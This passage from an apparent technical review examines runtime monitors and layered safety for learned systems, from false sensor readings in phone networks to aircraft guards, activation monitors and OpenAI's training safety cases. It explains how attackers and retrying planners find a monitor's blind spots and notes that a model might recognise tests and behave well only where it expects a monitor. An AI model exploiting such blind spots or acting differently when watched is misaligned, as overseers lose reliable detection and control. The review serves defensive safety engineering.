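Al-Eryani turned the same-readings argument into an exact condition for runtime assurance. Al-Eryani considers a mobile phone network in which a learned controller balances the load between cells, the areas that individual base stations serve. A monitor hands control to a verified fallback when a cell comes too close to overload. Some of the monitor's measurements come from users' phones, which an attacker may own, and others from counters inside the base stations. Digital signatures do not rule out false measurements, because they prove only which device sent them.

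If a furnace has two thermometers, one reading 200 degrees and the other 900, and an attacker may control either one, no calculation can show which is right. A third thermometer makes it possible to identify the false reading, because the two thermometers the attacker doesn't control will agree. To withstand one false reading, the system therefore needs enough thermometers that any two could be removed and the rest would still determine the temperature.

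In general, suppose an attacker can falsify q channels, and the monitor may interrupt the controller only when the system has left its permitted region. The monitor can then guarantee safety if and only if removing any 2q channels would still leave enough information to determine the system's state. The condition requires 2q rather than q because the monitor cannot identify which channels are false. If a safe state and a dangerous one differ on only 2q channels, the attacker can make half of those readings fit the safe state while the accurate half fit the dangerous one, so the monitor cannot determine which state the system is in.

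The monitor doesn't always need the full state. If the harm is an overload in one particular cell, the remaining channels have to determine only the load in that cell. On a test network of six cells in a ring, with six phone channels, Al-Eryani calculated how many false channels the monitor could tolerate:

| What the monitor must recover | Trusted counters | Channels the attacker may control | False channels tolerated |
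|---|---|---|---|
| The load in every cell | 2 | Any | 1 |
| The load in one cell | 2 | Any | 2 |
| The total load | 2 | Any | 3 |
| The load in every cell | 3 | Any | 2 |
| The load in every cell | 3 | Phone channels only | 6 |

The gain is largest in the last row. Three trusted counters alone determine the load in every cell, so the monitor can ignore all six phone channels, even if all of them are false. With two counters, the monitor still depends on the phones, and the limit stays at 1 even when the attacker is restricted to phone channels.

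A narrower safety condition does not always help. When the harm was an overload in any of three cells, the limit stayed at 1. The position of the counters also had an unexpected effect. Two neighbouring counters raised the limit to 2, but two on opposite sides of the ring left it at 1.

The exact numbers apply only to this small network. The "if and only if" condition is still necessary when the measurements contain random noise, but it is no longer sufficient. An operator who estimates the network's behaviour from data can also get the limit wrong. In one test, a model error of about 0.14% raised the calculated limit from 1 to 3, although the true limit was still 1. Al-Eryani therefore recommends counting a state as recoverable only if the evidence for it exceeds a stated margin.

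If an attacker can influence everything the monitor reads, the tolerable number is zero. One proposal for supervising learned agents in phone networks gives each agent a trust score based on how well its reports match what the other agents expect. Al-Eryani tested such a score with five agents that accurately reported their measurements, which an attacker had falsified. No agent's score fell below 0.48, although the load deviation reached 35 times the overload limit. The monitor could detect ordinary faults, since the same score fell from 1.00 to 0.02 when a single agent's report was wrong. Attackers who adapt their inputs to the monitor have also evaded monitors that read a network's activations.

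### Random errors and chosen errors

A monitor that misses 5% of dangerous errors will miss about 50 of the next 1,000 if they resemble the errors on which engineers measured it. But an attacker who finds one input that the monitor misses can use it 1,000 times, and the monitor will miss it every time. The 5% measures how common such inputs are in a particular collection, not how hard they are to find, so Kaczmarek's limit on the risk of failure doesn't cover attacks.

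A system that tries again after each rejection can find a monitor's mistakes even when nobody intends it to. Language-model planners often retry in this way. Wan and colleagues consider a gate that tests each action a planner proposes and wrongly admits 5% of the unsafe ones. If the planner proposes ten unsafe actions in turn, and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that it admits at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 proposals, the chance is about 92%.

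The remedy is to calibrate for the whole set of actions. The gate lists the permitted actions before the planner chooses, and engineers limit the probability that the list contains any unsafe action. Wan and colleagues proved that such a limit is necessary and sufficient to bound, at each decision and for any planner, the chance that the system carries out an action from which the fallback is not known to be able to recover. The limit therefore covers repeated attempts and a planner that deliberately looks for the gate's mistakes, but the gate's readings still have to be reliable.

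### How defenders reply

Defenders can accept the same-readings argument and have the monitor intervene whenever its readings could come from a dangerous state. In the runway example, it would stop the aircraft in both scenes. Al-Eryani proved that a monitor never misses a dangerous state if it computes every state consistent with its readings and switches to the fallback when any of them is too close to the limit. This holds even with random noise, if the noise has a known bound.

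In a simulated attack, this cautious monitor kept the load within 58% of the overload limit. A monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred explanation never raised an alarm, and the load reached 53 times the limit. But the attacker could still make the cautious monitor call the fallback at will, so the attack disrupted the service instead of threatening safety.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) calls a monitor cautious if its risk estimate is never below that of an ideal monitor, but notes that even the ideal monitor can misjudge the risk because it does not see the system's true state. A cautious monitor may therefore still miss a danger. To avoid every miss, the monitor must respond to the worst state its readings allow, which causes more false alarms.

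Wan and colleagues describe two ways to avoid some of those interruptions. Engineers may be able to rule out the dangerous explanation by calculation. If a trusted instrument showed the aircraft on the centreline one second ago, an aircraft moving at 5 metres a second cannot now be 6 metres from it. Alternatively, the system can take an action that is safe under both explanations, such as continuing slowly while it collects more readings, and use the fallback only if no such action exists.

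Defenders also point out that the general theorems cover far more than any one product has to handle. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable with a suitable class of detectors when a clear gap separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri prove the same for a wider range of cases and describe a method that accepts an input only if it would be familiar under every possibility consistent with the training examples. This method never accepts an unfamiliar input if the assumptions about the data are true, and it raises fewer false alarms as training examples are added.

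The theorem about rulebooks does not apply to the taxiing network, which performs a fixed calculation on each image and does not write programs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes a similar exception in a much more pessimistic argument. It proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a safety property will survive a system's next change to its own code, but exempts narrow systems whose behaviour no longer changes. This exemption does not cover a software agent that writes and runs its own code. Its developers can still limit the programs it may run to a simple form that a gatekeeper can check, though this means refusing some safe ones.

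A narrow domain does not by itself defeat the same-readings argument, because a single pair of scenes with the same readings is enough to support it. An airport could rule out the dangerous scene by allowing the system only on runways without tar strips. The guarantee would then depend on someone inspecting the runways and on the network not mistaking any other marking for the centreline.

The most direct reply is to give the monitor a reading that differs between the two scenes. A GPS receiver accurate to 1 metre would show the aircraft near the centreline in one scene and at least 5 metres from it in the other. If the receiver is reliable and out of an attacker's reach, the monitor can stop the aircraft when it is in danger and let it continue otherwise, and the deterministic guarantee of runtime assurance applies again. Al-Eryani's three trusted counters do the same for the phone network.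 This works when the danger depends on something an instrument can measure, such as a position or a load, but no instrument measures whether the person asking about bank encryption is a historian or a thief.

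## The view that safety should rest on independent layers

Dependability engineers study how complex systems fail and how to show that they will fail rarely enough. Many accept that any single monitor will miss something, and conclude that no one should rely on a single mechanism to guarantee safety. They pair the complex component with a much simpler guard, chosen to have different weaknesses, and argue that the two together are safe.

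Engineers relied on independent layers long before they used neural networks. Nuclear protection systems often have several channels that measure different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, so that a mistake about one quantity leaves the other channels working. Littlewood and Rushby also cite Airbus flight controls, which combine differently designed software. Despite very heavy use, these controls have apparently had no critical failure in the parts where designers used this diversity. Such a record shows that diversity can work, but it takes years to build up, and an assessor cannot use it to predict how much safer a particular system will become when engineers add a guard.

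### The Sizewell B reactor

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has two protection systems, and either of them can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of software, which decide when to shut down, test the system's own hardware and manage its spare parts. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software contained no faults, so the requirement was that the system's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed, be at most 1 in 1,000.

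The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less, and uses no software. Its design is so simple that engineers might have been able to claim it had no faults. A regulator would probably not accept that claim as certain, but might accept it as very likely. One of the two authors worked on the assessment in the early 1990s, where the difficulty was combining a failure rate for one system with the probability that the other had no faults.

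Two systems' failure rates alone are not enough to calculate how often both fail together, because multiplying the rates assumes that the failures are independent. Suppose two programs each fail on 1 demand in 1,000. Out of a million demands, 2,000 are unusually hard, and each program fails only on a random half of those. Both programs then fail on about 500 of the same demands, while multiplying their failure rates would predict 1. Experiments with separately written programs have confirmed that their failures tend to coincide.

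### Why the two numbers can be multiplied

Littlewood and Rushby's theorem applies when one of the two systems may be perfect. "Perfect" here means that the system never violates its critical safety requirement, however long it runs. Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect, so that it would fail on at least one possible demand. The argument runs as follows:

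1. The pair fails only if A and B both fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the pair fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. The probability that A fails and B is imperfect equals pB times the probability that A fails, given that B is imperfect.
4. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design and is the same on every demand. It gives no information about whether A will fail on this one, so the last probability in step 3 is just pA.

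This gives the theorem:

> Probability that the pair fails on a demand ≤ pA × pB

Step 4 has to use B's imperfection rather than its failures, because if B fails on a demand, the demand is probably hard, and A is more likely to fail on it too. A flaw somewhere in B does not imply that A is more likely to fail on a given demand.

With pA at 1 in 1,000 and pB at 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000. If 100 teams each built B for the same kind of reactor by the same process, on average 99 would produce a perfect system, and their reactors' protection would never fail through a design fault. The remaining team's B might be useless, which would leave its reactor with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. The bound is the average over the 100 reactors, and no single reactor need have that failure rate.

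A formal proof that B meets its specification, a simple design and a clean test record are all evidence that B is perfect, but none is conclusive. If B fails even once in the final tests, engineers can no longer claim it is perfect and have to replace it entirely.

### What doubt about the numbers does

The theorem assumes that pA and pB are known, but in practice an assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood what the reactor needs, and so trust B less as well.

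Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the requirements well or badly. If they understood them well, pA is 1 in 10,000 and pB is 1 in 1,000. If they understood them badly, both are 19 times higher. On average, pA is 1 in 1,000 and pB is 1 in 100, and multiplying these averages gives 1 in 100,000. But pA times pB is 1 in 10 million in the good case and about 3.6 in 100,000 in the bad one, which averages about 1.8 in 100,000. Multiplying the averages understates the risk by almost half because pA and pB are both high in the same case.

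Littlewood and Rushby argue that beliefs about A and B should be linked only through causes that the two systems share, such as a misread requirement or a common sensor. The assessor can therefore account for these causes with C, the probability that something fundamental is wrong, and add it to the product of pA and pB. In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, pA is 1 in 1,000 and pB is 1 in 100, for a total of about 2 in 100,000. If engineers reduced both pA and pB to 1 in 10,000, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000 because C would not change.

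pB is probably the weakest number in this calculation. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but acknowledge that assessors have no experience of estimating the probability of imperfection.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, worked out what an assessor can conclude without estimating the link. The results can be very weak. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that pB is below 1 in 100. The guaranteed bound on the system's probability of failure is about 1 in 20, whereas the assessor might hope for a figure near 1 in 10 million. The bound is this weak because both 5% doubts may concern the same situation, and nothing the assessor has said rules out that A always fails and B is imperfect in that situation.

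If the assessor is also certain that pA is below 1 in 1,000 and pB below 1 in 10, the bound drops to at most 1 in 100,000. Some assessors multiply deliberately pessimistic figures to allow for a link they can't measure. Littlewood and Povyakalo show that adding one standard deviation to each average is always enough to make the product safe. In the example of the well or badly understood requirements, this method gives 3.6 in 100,000, which is above the correct 1.8 in 100,000.

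They also give a rule for confidence, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that pB is too, they can be 85% confident that the system's figure is below 1 in 100 million. That bound is far lower than 1 in 20, but it doesn't limit how bad the system may be in the other 15% of cases.

### Monitored systems on aircraft

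Because an aircraft in flight can't shut down as a reactor can, aircraft designers often use a different arrangement. One channel performs the whole function, and a monitor raises an alarm if that channel becomes unsafe. Other systems then ignore the channel, and something else on the aircraft has to take over its function.

A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million flight hours. If this type of aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures and none is to occur in that time, each may happen only about once in a billion flight hours. Experts from several certification authorities have doubted that careful development alone can give enough confidence that a single piece of software is this reliable, and have recommended fault-tolerant designs.

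Littlewood and Rushby extended their theorem to these designs. Because the working channel runs continuously, they count its failures by the hour:

> Undetected failures per hour ≤ M + (failures of the working channel per hour × probability that the monitor is imperfect)

M is the rate of failures caused by anything the channel and the monitor share, such as a sensor. If the channel fails once in 100,000 hours and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the product is one undetected failure in 100 million hours. Aviation guidelines already give this kind of credit by letting developers meet the strictest assurance level, A, with a working channel built to level C and a monitor built to level A.

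A monitor can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. The working channel's reliability gives no protection against false alarms, because an imperfect monitor can cause one on its own, whereas an undetected failure also requires a faulty channel. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that where false alarms are dangerous, the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect may have to be as low as 1 in a million. If extensive tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm, about 1 in 1,000 may be enough.

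American Airlines Flight 903 shows how much damage a false alarm can do. In May 1997, while its pilots were trying to recover an Airbus A300 from a series of stalls, the aircraft rolled at more than 40 degrees a second. A monitor's designers had considered such rates physically implausible, so the monitor treated the readings as a failed data connection. It triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays for a while. The monitor had met its requirements exactly, but the requirements were wrong for an aircraft in a stall.

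On another Airbus, a precaution probably meant to prevent false alarms suppressed a correct warning. In February 2005, two engines of an A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks was issuing the right commands but could not transmit them. An independent device was measuring the low fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

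### Does the theorem cover a statistical monitor?

Suppose a latent monitor on the taxiing aircraft is known to miss 5% of the network's dangerous errors. It is certainly imperfect, so pB is 1. The theorem still holds, but its bound becomes pA × 1, the failure rate of the network without a monitor. An engineer who writes 5% in place of pB has replaced a probability of imperfection with a failure rate, and step 4 of the proof no longer holds.

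Multiplying by 5% can still be correct without independence. The accounting rule multiplied an error rate of 1 in 1,000 by a miss rate of 5% because the monitor missed 5% of the errors that this network made, and that calculation follows from the definition of conditional probability. If the engineers had measured the 5% on artificially corrupted images, or on the errors of an earlier network, they would be assuming that the monitor does equally well on the current network's errors, which the theorem does not support.

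A narrower claim might qualify: the monitor raises an alarm whenever the score is at or above the threshold. This is either true of the software as a whole or false, whichever image arrives, and engineers can try to prove it. An assessor can therefore reasonably attach a probability of imperfection to it. But the claim does not cover dangerous errors that score below the threshold, so they need their own term:

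> Probability of an undetected dangerous error ≤ pA × (probability that the software is imperfect + miss rate of the monitor when its software works)

With pA at 1 in 1,000, a 1 in 1,000 chance of faulty software and a miss rate of 5%, the bound is 5.1 in 100,000. Perfect software would reduce it to 5.0. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the statistic's misses, which better code cannot reduce.

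Littlewood and Rushby concluded that "perfection" cannot also describe how well a monitored property matches the event it is supposed to reveal. Such a property is a model of the outside world and works better on some demands than on others, so engineers have to measure its quality as a reliability. Both the conventional roll-rate limit on Flight 903 and a learned latent statistic are indirect signs of the fault that matters.

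A long record without a miss would not by itself make a latent monitor possibly perfect. Littlewood and Rushby cite a result that, as failure-free operation accumulates, an assessor should increasingly attribute it to perfection rather than to a very small failure rate, but this holds only if the assessor already had some reason to think perfection possible. For a simple circuit, a proof provides such a reason. For a latent statistic, nobody has an argument that every dangerous error must raise the score, and the two runway scenes with identical readings are a reason to doubt it.

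The theorem is most useful when the guard checks the harm itself or something very close to it. A gate that opens only files inside a given folder, as in containment verification, checks the forbidden effect directly. A guard that compares a GPS position with the runway edge checks something very close to the harm, although the receiver's errors are still a reliability problem.

### Guarding AI with simpler layers

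In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) distinguish "safe AI", the attempt to make a model itself trustworthy, from "safe use of AI", in which engineers treat the model as an untrusted black box and check it from outside. They argue that assurance requires knowing how a system works and how it fails, which engineers know for conventional software but not for neural networks. They therefore want systems with defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection arranged so that no single failure can cause an accident.

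They are less confident about systems that consist mostly of AI. A self-driving car contains a lot of conventional engineering, and conventional software can guard much of what it does. But perceiving the surroundings without AI is difficult, so the guard for perception may have to be another network, different in design from the main one. For products built around a language model, they expect checking will usually involve more AI, although conventional software can check some answers that only AI could have produced. For example, verifying that a delivery schedule meets every deadline is much easier than devising one. General-purpose assistants are even harder to check, because nobody can easily specify what a correct answer is.

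A learned guard brings back the problem of two fallible programs, since neither network can be assumed perfect and the same fog may cause both to fail. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to build learned checkers that differ in design from the main system, and to demonstrate that these checkers fail less often than it does. This aim is sensible, but the demonstration would have to be statistical and cover the cases in which the main network fails.

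Even well-separated channels may depend on the same processed data. In October 2008 an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because software meant to remove false spikes from sensor data used a poor algorithm. That software had no differently designed backup. Littlewood and Rushby take the accident as a warning that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system. A camera network that supplied data to both the steering and the guard would also be a single point of failure.

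Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that aligning opaque models is intractable and that developers should stop trying. The case for external layers does not depend on this claim. If a guard catches the same share of dangerous errors, a model that makes half as many of them halves the remaining risk. In practice, an assessor has to decide how much credit to give each kind of protection.

### What a layer must show to earn credit

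For conventional equipment, two international standards deal with this question, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for those in process plants such as refineries. For a system that acts only occasionally, IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels by the probability of failure on demand. Level 1 covers probabilities from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100, and each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 covers 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in 100,000.

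The number alone does not earn the level. Developers also have to follow prescribed methods for avoiding design faults, which hardware failure rates do not capture, and the methods become more demanding at each level. IEC 61511 adds requirements about how layers relate to one another. Engineers must assess whether a common cause could disable several layers together, and they may not claim more than a tenfold reduction in risk from the plant's ordinary control system, however well it has performed. The standard's guidance on counting layers asks for four properties:

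- **Specificity:** the layer is designed to prevent the particular hazard.
- **Independence:** it works whatever has happened to the other layers.
- **Dependability:** it can be relied on to act, and reduces the risk at least tenfold.
- **Auditability:** people can test and inspect it regularly.

A latent monitor that misses 5% of dangerous errors would fall within level 1 on its miss rate alone. Its independence is harder to show, because it reads the activations of the network it guards, depends on the same camera, and often runs on the same computer. A guard that uses GPS and separate hardware has a much stronger case for credit as an independent layer, even if both guards caught the same share of errors in a trial.

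### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Developers of frontier models have begun to borrow this kind of argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

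卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines, describes three technical layers. The first is alignment training, which includes repairing flawed training tasks that reward cheating and tracking whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. The second is containment, in which developers harden the sandbox and its host computers, regularly attack both to find weaknesses, and keep records of the model's actions that nobody can alter. The third is live monitoring, which should catch a high proportion of known types of misaligned behaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically.

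People are a further check. A member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, extends the layered approach to deployment, under the heading "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle".

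Dependability engineers recommend this structure, but Bloomfield and Rushby would give the model itself no credit, whereas OpenAI counts the model's alignment as a layer. To earn credit for its layers by the standards of IEC 61511, OpenAI would need evidence of how often each one fails and whether a single cause could defeat several. A model's ability to recognise when people are testing it is an obvious candidate, since the model might behave well both in alignment tests and wherever it expects a monitor.

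The automatic pause, which stops training if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, is the part best suited to Littlewood and Rushby's theorem because it relies on a timer and a switch that engineers could keep simple and verify. It protects against staff being asleep, overloaded or reluctant to stop an expensive run. But the timer starts only when the monitor raises an alert, and an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour may not trigger one.

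## Do a network's internal statistics reveal its dangerous errors?

Researchers have to measure how well a latent monitor detects a network's dangerous errors, and the results depend on the statistic they compute and the kind of error they want to detect.

### How latent monitors compute their scores

Each neuron in a network outputs a number, and the numbers from one layer form a list called an activation vector. Many latent monitors compare the current vector with those the trained network produces on its training data.

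The simplest comparison records only which neurons are on. In many networks a neuron outputs zero unless its input is positive, so each image switches some neurons on and leaves the rest off. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, stored the on/off pattern of every training image that the network classified correctly, with a separate collection for each class. Their monitor raises an alarm if a new image's pattern is missing from the collection for the predicted class. Engineers can add a margin to avoid alarms over trivial differences. With a margin of 1, a monitor that has stored the pattern 001 also accepts 101, 011 and 000, each of which differs from it in one neuron.

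*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes a monitor that keeps more information by recording the lowest and highest value of each neuron. In a small example with a two-neuron layer, the first neuron's values for one class of training inputs run from 0 to 0.04 and the second's from 0.27 to 0.39. These ranges form a rectangle. If the network assigns a new input to this class, the monitor accepts activations of (0.02, 0.35), which lie inside the rectangle, and rejects (0.02, 0.50). With more neurons, the rectangle becomes a box with one dimension per neuron. If the activations for a class form several clusters, the monitor uses a box for each. The monitor never rejects an input that engineers used to build it.

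A box ignores how neurons vary together. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, explain how the Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

> d(a) = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

a is the current activation vector, and μ is the average activation vector over the training data. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies and how each pair of neurons varies together. For a single neuron, d is the number of standard deviations between its current activation and its average.

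Suppose two neurons each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they are usually high together or low together. For activations (x, y), the formula becomes d² = (x² − 1.8xy + y²) ÷ 0.19. The distance is about 1.5 for activations of (1.5, 1.5) and about 6.7 for (1.5, −1.5). Each value in the second pair is ordinary, but the combination is very unusual. A box that runs from −3 to 3 for each neuron would accept both pairs.

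These three monitors need only normal data. A linear probe also needs labelled examples of whatever it is supposed to detect. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

> score = σ(w · a + b)

The function σ does the conversion. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the dangerous examples score high and the others low. A probe can therefore give low scores to unusual activations that are unrelated to the danger, but its training examples may not represent later dangers.

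### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Patterns, boxes and Mahalanobis distances measure how unfamiliar an input looks to the network. Engineers want to know whether the network's output is wrong, which is a different question. On the taxiing aircraft, all four combinations can occur:

| | The network is right | The network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | On a clear morning, it finds the centreline. The monitor is rightly silent. | On a clear morning, it follows a strip of tar. The monitor misses the error. |
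| **Unfamiliar input** | In light snow, it still finds the centreline. The monitor raises a false alarm. | In heavy rain, it loses the centreline. The monitor catches the error. |

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss every error on a familiar one. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how often this happens. They tested networks of two designs, trained on three standard image collections, on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar images. The unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, had changes such as blur or extra brightness, or were altered to fool the network. This gave 54 combinations. The researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect detector.

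When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of objects, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most combinations. It missed more when the images were altered or came from an attack. It also rejected many correct answers. For example, one network still classified over 80% of images correctly after a moderate increase in brightness.

Guérin and colleagues then ranked six real monitors by how well they detected unfamiliar images and again by how well they detected errors, and the two rankings differed. The box monitor caught the largest share of errors but did not lead in detecting unfamiliar images. A simple version, built only from training images that the network had classified correctly, caught 77% of errors on average, and about a third of its alarms were false. Errors were common in these tests. If they were rare, as they should be in a safety-critical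 system, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

These results count against the suggestion in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) that testing whether a correctness monitor recognises artificially altered data as unfamiliar may be enough to check it. A monitor could pass that test and still miss every error on ordinary data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) recommends judging monitors by the wrong predictions they detect. It also recommends testing each kind of threat separately, because a monitor that works on new objects may fail on sensor noise.

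### How a novel input can produce familiar activations

Networks work partly by discarding information. A network that reads handwritten digits should respond in much the same way to an upright 7 and a slanted one. A neuron might subtract the brightness of an image's right half from that of its left half, and output zero for every image that is brighter on the right. It would output 0.5 for an image with a left brightness of 0.8 and a right brightness of 0.3, and also for one with 0.6 and 0.1. If the other neurons don't preserve the differences between such images, no later layer can recover them, and neither can a monitor that reads a later layer.

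Henzinger and colleagues assume that a network's late layers respond similarly to inputs of the same class and differently to inputs of different classes. Training encourages this for the classes the network has to distinguish, but it doesn't require the network to separate unknown objects from known ones. They acknowledge that a novel input can fall inside one of their monitor's boxes and be accepted, and they suggest running another kind of detector alongside the monitor.

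Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan trained a network to recognise digits, then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothes. It classified about 4,000 of them as a digit with a probability of at least 95%. The experiment examined only the network's outputs, so it does not establish how many of these pictures a box monitor would have accepted. But the outputs depend entirely on the last hidden layer, so its activations for those 4,000 pictures must have resembled those for digits in the respects that determine the answer. If a novel and a familiar input match in everything the monitor reads, they form the kind of pair that the same-readings argument requires.

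### What "provably robust" monitors prove

Some activation monitors come with a mathematical proof, which can make them sound safer than they are. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes one designed to reduce false alarms, which tiny changes in lighting could trigger on a laboratory race track. For each training image, Cheng calculated the lowest and highest value that each monitored neuron could take if every pixel changed by up to a small amount Δ. The monitor accepts every value in this range.

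The theorem guarantees that the monitor raises no alarm on any image whose pixels are all within Δ of those in a training image. It does not guarantee that the network's answer is right or that the monitor catches errors. Widening the accepted ranges can only remove alarms, including correct ones. If an attacker changes a training image by less than Δ and the network's answer becomes wrong, the theorem guarantees that the monitor will miss the error.

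The method cut the false-alarm rate on the track from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected dark conditions, a construction site and ice about as often as before. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms rarely raised an alarm at all.

Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe how a box monitor can contribute to a stronger proof. Engineers list some unsafe outputs, then prove that no activations inside the box can make the remaining layers produce one. This is much easier than verifying the whole network, because the proof leaves out the image and all the earlier layers. While the monitor raises no alarm, the activations are inside the box, so the network cannot produce an output on the list.

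This deterministic guarantee depends on a latent monitor, but it covers only outputs that engineers can identify as unsafe without knowing what the camera sees. They could use it to rule out extreme steering commands. But a gentle left turn may be correct on one side of the runway and dangerous on the other, and engineers cannot tell these cases apart with a proof that leaves out the image.

### Tests on perception networks

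Early tests showed that the share of errors a monitor misses depends strongly on how many alarms users will accept. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka tried their pattern monitor on a digit-reading network that was wrong on 1.19% of images. With no margin, the monitor raised an alarm on 7.66% of images, and their figures imply that it caught about 69% of the errors. With a margin of 2, it raised an alarm on 0.6% of images and caught about 16% of the errors.

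More recent work uses harder tasks. Dario and colleagues, whose box monitor missed about four in five errors on ordinary runway images, also tested it on images that they had corrupted with fog, blur, noise or extra brightness. They compared the box monitor with one that ignores the network and checks four simple properties of the image, such as its brightness and the number of edges. The table converts their results into the share of wrong and right answers that each monitor rejected:

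| Test images | Network wrong | Box monitor: wrong answers rejected | Box monitor: right answers rejected | Image monitor: wrong answers rejected | Image monitor: right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 20% | 20% | 8% | 20% | 19% |
| Severe fog | 29% | 27% | 13% | 96% | 94% |
| Severe brightness | 61% | 34% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Severe defocus blur | 62% | 21% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
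| Severe noise | 82% | 6% | 46% | 100% | 100% |

In every row, the image monitor rejected right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, so it detected bad conditions but gave almost no information about which answers were wrong. In fog, for example, it caught 96% of the errors but also rejected 94% of the correct answers.

The box monitor partly separated right from wrong answers in the first three rows, so the activations contained some information about errors. In severe blur and noise, however, it rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones. This may be because it checks activations only where the network has detected a runway, so it has nothing to check when the network misses the runway.

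In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) focus mainly on overlooked objects. Using recordings of real drives, they monitored a network that detects road users from LiDAR measurements. They counted a frame (a single scan) as containing an error if the network failed to locate a road user to within 3 metres, in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side. Their monitor summarises the activations of the network's early and middle layers over four frames. They trained it on over 22,000 labelled frames, about 3,000 of which contained an error.

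On 6,019 new frames, including 918 with an error, the monitor's AUROC was 0.704. AUROC is the chance that a random frame with an error scores higher than a random frame without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The monitor had to reject 24% of the good frames to catch half of the errors, 64% to catch 90%, and 76% to catch 95%. Random alarms would have to reject 95% of the good frames to catch 95% of the errors, so the activations did help, but a car could hardly drive with so many false alarms. Yatbaz and colleagues describe the monitor as a warning signal that needs little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

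Two of the study's comparisons help explain the result. A score based only on distance from normal activations reached an AUROC of 0.617, so learning from labelled errors helped considerably. The network's own confidence scored 0.436, worse than guessing. Frames with errors tend to contain more objects, and the network is usually confident about at least one of them. The study counts every missed road user, whether or not the miss could have caused a collision, so the figures for dangerous errors alone might be better or worse.

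Latent monitors can do much better when they evaluate a whole task. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the activations of a vision-language-action model as it controls a robot. On one set of simulated tasks, it flagged 94% of failing attempts by the time they ended, with false alarms on about 8% of successful ones. The monitor gets many readings from each failing attempt, which probably makes failures easier to detect than errors in a single frame. The 94% counts any alarm raised before the attempt ends, so some alarms may come too late to be useful.

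The monitor adjusts its threshold as it runs, using only successful attempts. When the researchers also used failed attempts, the monitor began classifying failures as normal and flagged only 29% of them. In tests of what they call compound drift, the false alarm rate rose to between 19% and 37% when failures became frequent.

### Probes in language models

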